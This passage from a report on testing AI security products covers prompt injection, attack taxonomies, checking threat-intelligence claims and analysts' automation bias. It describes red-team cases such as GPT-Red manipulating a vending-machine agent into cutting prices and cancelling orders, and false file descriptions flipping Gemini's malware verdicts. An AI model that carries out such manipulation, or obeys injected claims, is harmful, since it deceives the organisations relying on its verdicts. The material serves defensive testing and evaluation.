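A team that planned its defences around the simulation would have spent most of its effort on blocking direct commands, which the model already resisted. Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend treating simulations as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of robustness.

Simulating the surroundings, however, is often necessary. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, then had it attack the real agent. The attacks worked there too. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was useful for finding attacks, and testing the real agent showed whether they worked.

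A SOC can run a similar test on an isolated copy of its product that has the same model version, instructions and connections as the live one. This test doesn't involve the analysts, but testers can include them by planting known attacks in a live queue.

### Small samples and repeated tries

A success rate from a few dozen items is only a rough estimate. In the file experiment, a false account of the program changed Gemini's verdict from malicious to benign for 30 of 35 files, or 85.7%. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

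(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 successes in 35, the interval runs from about 71% to 94%. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times with new random samples of similar files, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula is especially useful when no attack succeeds. GPT and Claude judged none of the same 35 files benign, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. With zero successes in 120 items, the upper limit is about 3%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 380 items with no successes. Even then, the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that an attacker writes something better.

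An attacker may try more than once. If each try has a 12% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. But a 12% rate could mean that the attack always works on 12% of emails and never on the rest, in which case ten tries on the same email would be no better than one.

Real results fall somewhere in between, as they did in the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. On the benchmark in the AutoPI comparison, Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on the first try and 87.4% after 100 tries. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have passed 87.4% by the fourth. In a few scenarios, the target may be unable to do what the attacker wants even when the user asks for it directly.

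Testers should measure and report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries, instead of calculating the later figures from the first. They should also say whether a "success rate" is the share of tries that worked or the share of items on which any try worked.

### Testing again after an update

A vendor can switch a security product to a new model, rewrite its instructions or connect another data source without any visible sign. Any of these changes may alter how the product responds to manipulation. OpenAI reports that attacks imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

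Updates can also make a model more vulnerable. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's account of training a model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in. A retest that covered only tool results would have shown an improvement.

Rerunning a fixed set of attacks shows whether an old weakness has returned. Because the attacks are identical, any change in the results must come from the product or from ordinary variation between runs. The set gradually becomes easier as developers train against known attacks, so each retest also needs a new adaptive search. Keeping some attacks secret from the vendor helps, because the vendor might otherwise train the product to pass.

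### What lists of attack types contribute

Three public frameworks help testers decide what to try. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aim at each stage and the techniques for achieving it. It also includes countermeasures and case studies. Each technique has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. For example, "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. These ratings help a SOC with limited time choose what to test first.

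The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists the taxonomy's main categories as evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and abuse. Disguising a malware file is evasion, and planting a forged report in a threat-intelligence collection is poisoning. The shared vocabulary lets a buyer and a vendor check that they mean the same thing by a "poisoning test".

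OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) gives attack scenarios and countermeasures for each, and links them to the NIST and MITRE frameworks. Prompt injection again ranks first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded cases in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects what practitioners consider dangerous, not how often attacks happen or succeed.

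A vendor can truthfully claim to have tested every item on such a list and still have learned very little. The single OWASP entry for prompt injection covers all 132 kinds of attack in AutoPI's catalogue, so a vendor could claim to have tested that entry after trying one fixed attack. The lists also go out of date. By Vectra AI's count, ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 in November, and MITRE (2026) credits one project with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

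AutoPI's detailed catalogue classifies attacks by how they present an instruction to the model, so it omits false statements that contain no instruction. A false claim that a program belongs to a security company, or that an administrator approved a scan, may be of this kind. Such claims were among the most effective manipulations of logs and files, so testers of a SOC product would have to add them to the catalogue.

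## Checking a threat-intelligence report claim by claim

A threat-intelligence report can list a correct file hash and attribute the attack to the wrong group, so analysts have to check each claim separately. Some claims take a minute to check, and others may stay unsettled for years. By contrast, someone who tests a triage agent with a phishing email knows the single right verdict in advance.

### Five claims in one short report

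Suppose an AI product sends a shipping company this invented report:

> Attackers have been emailing fake invoices to shipping companies since early March. The attached file has the hash 7c1e…b204. Once opened, it connects to invoice-check.example, which the attackers use to control infected computers. They get in through spearphishing links (T1566.002). The group behind the campaign is Copper Finch. Companies should block invoice-check.example.

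A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. T1566.002 is the ID of an attack technique in a public catalogue. The times in the table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Claim | What would confirm it | Time to check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file hash | The cited source lists it for this attachment, and a malware database or an analysis of the file shows that it is malicious | Minutes for a lookup, hours for an analysis | Whether attackers used the same file against other companies |
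| The domain's role | A recording of the malware taking orders from the domain | Minutes if a recording exists, an hour or more to make one | Whether the domain also has legitimate users, and whether the attackers still control it |
| The technique | A passage describing what the attackers did, compared with the catalogue's definition | About ten minutes | Steps of the attack that nobody recorded |
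| The attribution | Several independent features that link the campaign to this group and to no other | Days, if it is possible at all | Whether another group shared or imitated the tools |
| The advice to block | Confirmation of the domain's role, and a search of the company's records for staff who use the domain | Minutes to an hour | How soon the attackers will switch to another domain |

Before any of these checks, the analyst can open the cited source and see whether it contains the claim. If it doesn't, the AI made the mistake. If it does, the claim may still be false, because the AI may have copied an error or a forgery.

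The advice to block the domain depends on the domain's role and very little on who the attackers are. An analyst with only fifteen minutes should check the domain's role and mark the attribution as unchecked.

### Hashes and domains

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models get such details right. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built the test from the daily work of the company's threat-intelligence analysts. On a set of 1,310 indicators, GPT-4o had an extraction precision of 0.82 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.85, so about one in six of the indicators they listed was wrong.

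In one case, a model presented a commit ID as the hash of a malicious file. A commit ID identifies a saved change in a software project and can have the same format as a file hash. A program that checks only the format would miss this mistake, but an analyst who read the surrounding sentence in the source would notice it.

A database lookup can confirm a file hash, but a failed lookup is only weak evidence that the hash is wrong. Chen and colleagues include a sample report that their AI system wrote about attacks on Ivanti's remote-access products. The report lists four file hashes, only one of which was in VirusTotal's database. The other three may be wrong, or may belong to malware nobody had yet uploaded. The report links each hash to a web page, so an analyst can at least check that the source lists it.

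The domain's role is harder to check because malware also contacts harmless sites, for example to test whether a computer is online. Attackers also reuse infrastructure across campaigns. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that investigated suspicious traffic in a financial network. The agent linked the traffic to the malware QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the infrastructure belonged to a different malware family, IcedID. The researchers recommend recording how many campaigns each indicator has appeared in and giving little weight to common ones.

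### Technique labels

The number T1566.002 comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques attackers use against computer systems. Each technique has a number, a name and a description, and many have subtypes. T1566 is phishing, T1566.001 is phishing with an attachment, and T1566.002 is phishing with a link. Defenders use the labels to compare reports and to find gaps in their own detection. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI, is modelled on ATT&CK.

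The invented report describes an attachment but gives the label for links. A company that trusted the label might tighten its checks on links but not on attachments.

The Microsoft system appears to have made the same mistake in a sample report on a botnet of MikroTik routers. It chose the label for phishing links with medium confidence, although the report describes zip files attached to the emails. It chose another label with high confidence, saying that the attackers used stolen credentials. But the report describes routers that came with a blank administrator password, so the attackers would not have needed to steal one. A careful reader could catch both problems without opening another source.

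In the benchmark, the models did worst at labelling techniques. Chen and colleagues compared the models' labels with 1,565 that experts had assigned. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23. At those rates, for a report with ten techniques, the model would list about eight and get only about two right. Some mismatches may be differences of judgement, since the experts also had to interpret each article.

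Software can catch some of these errors. One model gave the correct number, T1556.004, but the name of a different technique, and looking up the number in the catalogue would reveal the mismatch. The lookup can't confirm that the attackers used the technique, even when the number and name match.

Results also depend heavily on the test. Meng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 0.75 on a combined measure of precision and recall when extracting techniques, while GPT-4o scored about 0.25 on the equivalent measure in the Microsoft benchmark. The two tests used different models, data and questions, so the gap doesn't measure progress. To find out how well a product labels techniques, an organisation has to check a sample of the product's own reports.

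### Attribution

Attribution depends on connections between many pieces of evidence, and models often make false connections. Meng and colleagues tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and models specialised for security. The tasks came from four published benchmarks and from public databases. They found three main types of failure:

| Type of failure | What happens | General-purpose models | Security models |
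|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model treats things that appear together as connected | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources conflict, and the model gives an unstable or outdated answer | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Constrained generalisation | The model applies a familiar pattern to a new threat | 33.7% | 31.1% |

The percentages are shares of the whole data set, and a single case can involve more than one type.

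When a threat report mentioned one of the many software flaws listed in a monthly Microsoft security bulletin, GPT-5 wrongly concluded that attackers had exploited all the others in the same campaign. In another case, a model blamed a group called Silence for attacks on the file-transfer product MOVEit because the attackers had used a tool associated with that group. Later evidence pointed only to the ransomware group Cl0p.

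Meng and colleagues propose rules that work like a claim-by-claim review. For every group or tool it names, the model must quote a passage and state the relationship, and the system rejects the claim if the passage only mentions both names. The model must also check whether an indicator is distinctive or widely reused, and give the dates of conflicting reports. With a full set of such rules, failures caused by conflicting reports fell from 25.4% to 4.2% in general-purpose models. Failures on previously unseen attack patterns fell less, from 22.3% to 7.9%, perhaps because there is little to quote about a new threat.

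### Rating the source and the claim

Intelligence services have long rated the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it reports. In the widely used Admiralty Code, each source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if its reliability can't be judged. Each claim gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its credibility can't be judged.

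If an unknown forum user posts the hash from the invented report and the company's analysts find the same file on an infected computer, the source is still rated F, but the claim is now rated 1. If a security company with a good record names Copper Finch without giving reasons, the source might be rated B, but the claim is rated only 3, for "possibly true". A single trust score would probably rank the attribution above the hash, although the hash has much better evidence. A rating of 1 requires independent confirmation, so copies of the same blog post don't count.

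For an AI-written report, the letter should describe the source the AI cites, since the AI did not observe the attack. If the AI cites nothing, the claim may come from its memory, and an analyst has no source to rate. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested the memory of three models by giving them the names and descriptions of known groups. The models gave the correct country of origin for 70 to 78% of the groups, but recalled at most 17% of the software flaws those groups had exploited.

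### Inconsistent answers and unreliable confidence

Mezzi and colleagues' main experiment tested how models read real reports when no attacker is trying to mislead them. It used 350 reports, averaging about 3,000 words each, on campaigns by 86 groups. Earlier studies had mostly tested models on single sentences or short paragraphs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 had to extract four items from each report. The table gives the range of results across the three models when they were given no examples or extra training.

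| Item | Precision | Recall | GPT-4o's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.16 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.25 |
| Software flaws exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.28 |
| Method of attack | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.13 |

The models found most of the exploited flaws, but about three in ten of the flaws they listed were wrong. Real reports often mention other groups and earlier campaigns, and the models mixed these up with the campaign being described. Giving the models worked examples or training them further helped in some cases and hurt in others. After further training, GPT-4o's score for naming the group fell from 0.87 to 0.68, while Gemini's combined score for the method of attack rose from 0.71 to 0.87.

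To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task ten times with the settings that allow the least randomness. The models' scores varied little, with ranges of at most 0.02 for extracting facts from reports and 0.06 for recalling facts about groups. But these ranges describe total scores, so they could miss changes in individual answers. If a model replaces one correctly identified flaw with another on the second run, its score stays the same, but a company that follows the list will patch different software.

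Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Among answers with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time. The calibration error in the table sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (n_b/N) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. An error of 0.28 means that GPT-4o's confidence about software flaws was off by 28 percentage points on average. The formula doesn't show the direction of the error, but Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident. If GPT-4o had been 90% confident in every flaw it listed and overconfident by 28 points, 62% of those flaws would have been right.

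The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the words of its answer. They did not test labels such as "high confidence" that models write in reports, so readers have even less reason to rely on those. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In tests by Meng and colleagues on a different data set, GPT-5 linked threats to the right group 89% of the time, so about one attribution in nine was still wrong.

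### Combining expert feedback with lookups

Chen and colleagues use both people and databases to check the work of the Threat Research Agent, which wrote the Ivanti and MikroTik reports. The agent starts from one article, searches for related material, and uses a language model to select the relevant pages and draft a report with citations. Other components compare hashes, addresses and technique labels with outside sources such as VirusTotal. Experts then correct the draft and suggest further questions, and the developers add this feedback to the agent's instructions.

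The table compares each model on its own with the same model inside the agent.

| Model | Indicator precision | Technique precision | Technique recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| o3-mini | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, trained on security data | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on security data | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

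The paper's text reports a gain of 26 percentage points in indicator precision, but its detailed results show gains of only 2 to 5 points. Even with the agent, most technique labels were wrong, and recall fell slightly for every model. With GPT-4o, extracting the indicators took about four times as long. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the experts and how much from the lookups.

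The agent's descriptions of attackers improved more. On a five-point scale, their accuracy score rose from 1.5 to 2.7 with GPT-4o and from 3.7 to 3.9 with o3-mini. GPT-4o also judged the descriptions, using criteria that senior experts had helped write. After two rounds of adjustment on about 100 articles, the experts agreed with more than 95% of its judgements. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria as the experts would, but an expert who relies on the same article as the model may miss the same false claim.

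### Sending only disagreements to people

Expert review of every draft is expensive, so Meng and colleagues used a cheaper method to sort thousands of model failures into types. GPT-5, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 independently labelled each failure. In a second round, each model saw the others' labels and labelled the failure again. A person examined the case only if the models disagreed or any had changed its label. Fewer than 1.8% of cases went to a person.

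The researchers used this method to classify failures, but a company could apply it to the claims in a report. It would flag a claim that one model gets wrong and the others get right, even if that model then switches to the majority answer, because a changed answer counts as a warning. But if all four models make the same mistake in both rounds, nobody reviews the claim.

Models can make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text and, in a review, would all read the same article. If a blog wrongly names Copper Finch, four models that rely on it will agree on Copper Finch.

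The experiment provides some evidence that the models share errors. One type of failure was "overfitted reasoning", in which a model relies on a memorised association, for example between a tool and a group. Human annotators assigned this label to 7.6% of cases. GPT-5 assigned it to 14.4%, Gemini to 11.3% and a debate among the four models to 12.4%, so all three overused the label. The full method, which includes human review of disputed cases, still assigned it to 10.0%. These figures are totals, so they don't show how often the models made the same error on the same case.

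A small review queue can therefore be misleading. Suppose a company checks 10,000 claims this way and sends 180 to analysts, but the models confidently agree on the wrong answer for 300 others. The analysts would never see those 300, even if they judged all 180 correctly. Adding a fifth model with similar training would help little. The company would find some of these errors by comparing claims with evidence that the models did not read, or by checking a random sample of the claims they agreed on.

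Meng and colleagues also tested a check that needs only one model. They changed details that should not matter, such as the date of a report or the victim's industry, and asked the model the same question again. The consistency score is the share of altered versions that produce the original answer, and a low score triggers a warning. Combining the answers from the altered versions into a final answer raised GPT-5's score for recognising false flags (evidence planted to implicate someone else) from 0.68 to 0.77. The check catches answers that depend on irrelevant details, but it misses a false attribution that the model repeats in every version.

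### Accepting a report and verifying it

Analysts who approve an AI's output have not necessarily verified it. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked three security analysts to accept or reject the output of five models. The analysts accepted 90.2% of GPT-5.1's identifications of attackers and 93.9% of Gemini 3's. The paper doesn't report how many outputs the analysts judged or whether they looked anything up, so these percentages measure how often the output satisfied them.

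The benchmark also scored two of the same tasks automatically. Success there meant that a correct answer appeared among a model's ten highest-ranked suggestions.

| Task | Model | Automatic score | Accepted by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a response plan | GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Recommending a response plan | Lily, a small security model | 67.2% | 79.2% |
| Suggesting tools to fix a flaw | GPT-5.1 | 98.2% | 84.6% |
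| Suggesting tools to fix a flaw | Qwen3 | 83.6% | 61.2% |

The analysts accepted Lily's plans more often than expected from the automatic score, and Qwen3's tools much less often. This shows that acceptance is a poor substitute for the automatic score, and neither involves tracing a claim back to evidence. The table can't show which output was wrong, because the analysts may have judged different items.

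The analysts' average acceptance rates were usually close, but the analysts may still have disagreed on individual items. Two analysts who each accept 90 of 100 outputs could reject different sets of ten. Analysts also tend to accept an automated system's output.

The MikroTik report drew praise even though it contained errors. An expert was impressed that the system had mentioned the blank administrator passwords, a detail the expert had missed despite reading several articles. That feedback is useful, but it covers only one claim and not the technique labels in the same report, including the one for phishing links.

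Research on AI for open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available information, has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and examined 48 of them in detail. More than 20 named invented statements as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system produced them. That system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a purpose-built collection of documents, and its rate was 4%. Its factual accuracy was 92%, so the 4% evidently doesn't include every error. It also failed to complete 11% of its tasks. Other researchers can't repeat the test because the data are private.

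Many designers of such systems rely on a person to catch the remaining mistakes. But Palmieri and colleagues found no study of an AI agent that tested whether human oversight worked. They recommend that AI systems help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. This is reasonable on the evidence so far, if analysts have time to verify.

Software can do part of the checking. The review describes Verify-and-Edit, a method that splits a model's reasoning into individual claims, compares each with retrieved evidence and revises those the evidence doesn't support. It improved accuracy by 4.5% and 5.9% on two tests of general knowledge. None of the reviewed studies tested it on threat intelligence, where the retrieved evidence may itself be forged.

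### A form for recording the result

A useful feedback form has one row for each claim. Two analysts might fill it in like this for the invented report:

| Claim | Evidence | Error type | Confidence | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Cited blog lists it for the attachment; malware database has a match | None | High | Analyst A |
| Domain controls infected computers | Sandbox recording shows the file receiving commands from it | None | Moderate | Analyst A |
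| Technique T1566.002 | Cited blog describes an attachment | Wrong label; should be T1566.001 | High | Analyst B |
| Attribution to Copper Finch | One blog names the group without reasons (rated B3) | Unsupported | High | Analyst B |
| Advice to block the domain | Not checked | – | – | – |

Each claim should be narrow enough to be true or false as a whole. "The attackers used a phishing link to install malware that contacts this domain" is three claims, and a reviewer who confirms one may seem to have confirmed all three.

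The evidence entry should include a link, the date and a saved copy of the passage. Palmieri and colleagues point out that online sources often change or disappear after someone collects them, and that none of the studies they reviewed preserved copies. Without a copy, a second analyst can't tell whether the AI misread the page or the page changed later.

The type of error shows what needs fixing. If the AI invented a hash, requiring it to quote its source might help. If it correctly copied a hash from a false report, the problem is the choice of sources. Other useful error categories are outdated information, wrong labels, and treating two things as connected because they appear together.

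The confidence entry records how sure the reviewer is of the finding, not how sure the AI was. Analyst B is highly confident that the blog gives no reason for naming Copper Finch, but that doesn't mean Analyst B believes another group was responsible. The reviewer's name lets colleagues ask questions and check whether the reviewer had relevant expertise, since a malware specialist who can judge the hash well may judge the attribution poorly.

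A thumbs-up records almost none of this. Suppose Analyst A checks the hash, likes the clear writing and gives the report a thumbs-up. The product's developers then have a positive rating for a report with a wrong technique label, an unsupported attribution and an unchecked recommendation. If the product learns from the rating, it may become more likely to repeat all three. A thumbs-down would be just as unclear, because it would also count against the correct hash.

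The developers also can't calculate an error rate from thumbs-up ratings. If 90 of 100 reports receive a thumbs-up, the share of correct attributions could still be very low or very high. With the form, they could count how many of the checked attributions were wrong and report the unchecked ones separately. The form takes longer to fill in, so a busy team might require it only for claims that would lead someone to block a domain, close an alert or name a group in public.

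## How analysts judge when they can see the AI's verdict

Most security AI products show analysts a verdict and an explanation before the analysts have formed their own opinion. People who work with automated aids often accept the aid's output over contrary evidence or their own checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews decades of research on this bias. The research distinguishes between following wrong advice and missing problems that the aid did not flag, which in a SOC means missing an attack.

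Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all with experience of language models, and asked them to rate five risks. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that when a tool works well, people skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. The interviews did not measure how often analysts accept a wrong verdict, which would take an experiment.

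### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono ran a randomised controlled trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails taken from real reports by Microsoft employees. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and had no help from the AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
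- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. He took malicious emails, changed the verdict to benign and attached a plausible explanation. For example, he gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the explanation the agent had written for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. He also gave some harmless emails a false malicious verdict. Each analyst's queue contained one email with each kind of false verdict, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that had correct verdicts. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which was true of the queue.

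Bono calculated the gains from the agent by assuming that analysts would read only the emails it called malicious, as in the real product. With a perfect agent, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the control group. With an agent whose precision and recall are both 80%, analysts would find 5.0 times as many per minute and have an F1 score of 0.77. If, in addition, 20% of the emails were malicious, they would find only 3.1 times as many per minute. About four-fifths of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent called benign, and the rest came from seeing its verdicts and explanations.

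The effect on recall is less clear. The control group's recall was 79%. With the 80% agent, the Aware group's recall was 70%, because the agent passed 80% of the malicious emails to the analysts, who confirmed 88% of them. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a drop of 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). He concludes that the productivity gains come without a loss of protection.

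That conclusion is too strong. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. The trial was too small to answer one of Bono's research questions, which was whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, for example within 3 points.

### When the AI was wrong

The Aware group judged the whole queue, including the emails the agent had labeled benign. The table compares the group's mistakes with those of the control group, which judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdict.

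| Email | Agent's verdict | Mistakes, Aware group | Mistakes, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Of the 56 analysts who saw a false benign verdict on a malicious email, 26 (46%) missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 (17%) who saw no verdict. A false malicious verdict made little measurable difference. The Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, which Bono takes as further evidence that analysts do not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts.

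The planted errors resemble the result of a successful attack on the agent, where the analyst sees a malicious email with a benign verdict and a plausible explanation. But a manipulated agent would write about the actual email and might repeat the attacker's claims, which could be more convincing than Bono's borrowed explanations. It might also write something odd, or the analyst might notice the attacker's text in the email. The trial measured how people respond when the agent is wrong, but not how easily an attacker can make it wrong.

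The results also allow a rough estimate of when showing the verdict starts to do harm. If s is the share of malicious emails that the agent calls benign, and analysts review every email, then

share of malicious emails missed = s × 46% + (1 − s) × 12%

With s at 20%, as in the trial, analysts would miss about 19%, much the same as the control group. But if manipulation raised s to 60%, they would miss 32%. The two groups would miss the same share if s were about one in six, although this estimate depends on small differences that may be due to chance.

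Some of this deference was reasonable. Suppose an email looks malicious to an analyst, but the agent calls it benign. The analyst has been told that only one in 20 benign verdicts is wrong, so the odds that the email is malicious start at 1 to 19. Unaided analysts flagged 83% of the malicious emails with planted benign verdicts and 35% of the harmless emails that the agent correctly called benign. An analyst's suspicion therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which gives an 11% chance that the email is malicious. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so flagging an email earned more points on average only if the chance that it was malicious was above 20%. At 11%, an analyst who wanted the most points should have accepted the verdict.

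The same reasoning fails against an attacker because the 95% figure applies to ordinary mail. Analysts who rely on that figure will trust the agent most when an attack has worked.

The instructions may also explain why analysts checked malicious verdicts more carefully, since they had been told that these were less reliable. The evidence that analysts defer more to false benign verdicts than to false malicious ones is weaker than the table suggests. The estimated effect of false malicious verdicts is a 6-point increase, but the true effect could be anything from a 13-point decrease to a 24-point increase. On a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two effects about one time in 15. The evidence that analysts defer to false benign verdicts at all is much stronger.

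The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the Aware group, the malicious email with the false verdict always came after the first five, among 19 harmless ones, and analysts may have stopped expecting an attack by then. In the control group it could appear anywhere. The Blind group saw the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the two explanations, but Bono does not report it. He also made the false benign verdicts from only ten emails, and he works for Microsoft, which sells the product. Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate the unfavourable 46%, although Bono uses it to support closing benign verdicts without review.

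Professional experience did not prevent the effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs found weaker evidence or none. Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and they still missed far more attacks when the agent was wrong. But their pay depended partly on speed, and they were not protecting their own organisation.

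### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Analysts handling real alerts may be more careful. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an AI assistant, the Companion, around the team's existing workflow. The Companion collects evidence from logs and reputation services and drafts a report, but it can't close an alert or change any system. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 tickets, the SOC's records of alerts.

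The analysts reused the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), including 35 where they kept it word for word. They accepted its conclusions less often, agreeing with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and keeping its recommendation on 74 (69%). An analyst who copies a draft may therefore still disagree with it. The table shows how the verdicts compared; some of its counts are calculated from totals that Banstola and colleagues report.

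| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

In all seven outright disagreements, the Companion classified the alert as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. In one, the Companion was clearly wrong. The alert included a link to background on a known malware sample, and the Companion treated the sample as if it were on the university's computer. The other six were matters of judgement. Four involved suspicious traffic that the firewall had already blocked. The analysts considered these cases closed, but the Companion still classified them as malicious.

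The analysts did not overturn any of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. But nobody re-examined these tickets independently, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts did not judge accuracy independently because they had read the Companion's reasoning. The results therefore show that analysts can reject a false alarm, but provide little evidence about whether they would notice an attack the Companion had missed.

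The analysts sometimes caught subtle mistakes. The Companion once invented a suspicious web address that fitted the kind of alert it was investigating, and an analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this and the disagreements as signs that the analysts remained vigilant. They also note that the Companion was not officially approved and that analysts used it at their own risk, which may have made them more careful. By the end, one analyst said they did not work tickets without it.

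The setting also limits the results. Analysts chose which tickets to give to the Companion, three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the researchers kept changing the system. The study took place at a single university, where some unusual traffic is normal. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a tunnelling service, which can make a computer reachable from outside the network. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels. The Companion did not have this information, but an intruder using the same service would benefit if analysts assumed the tunnel belonged to a student.

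### Judging before seeing the verdict

If seeing the AI's verdict influences analysts, one remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before accepting an AI's answer. Other versions delay the answer or ask people to explain why it might be wrong.

The analysts in Bono's control group never saw a verdict, so their results give an idea of the possible benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, the agent calls 880 benign, and 24 of those are malicious. If people reviewed all 880 and made mistakes at the rates in the trial, the results would be roughly as follows.

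| Analysts' view | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails flagged, of 856 |
|---|---|---|
| With the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 |
| Without the verdict | 20 | 300 |

If the verdict were hidden, analysts would catch seven more attacks but flag 180 more harmless emails. Hiding it would also use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so a SOC could probably do this for only some of its alerts.

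This comparison assumes that the analyst's first judgement stands, but an analyst who then sees the AI's verdict may change a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this with pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a medical threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). This percentage isn't comparable with the 46% in the phishing trial, because the AI was not wrong in every assessment.

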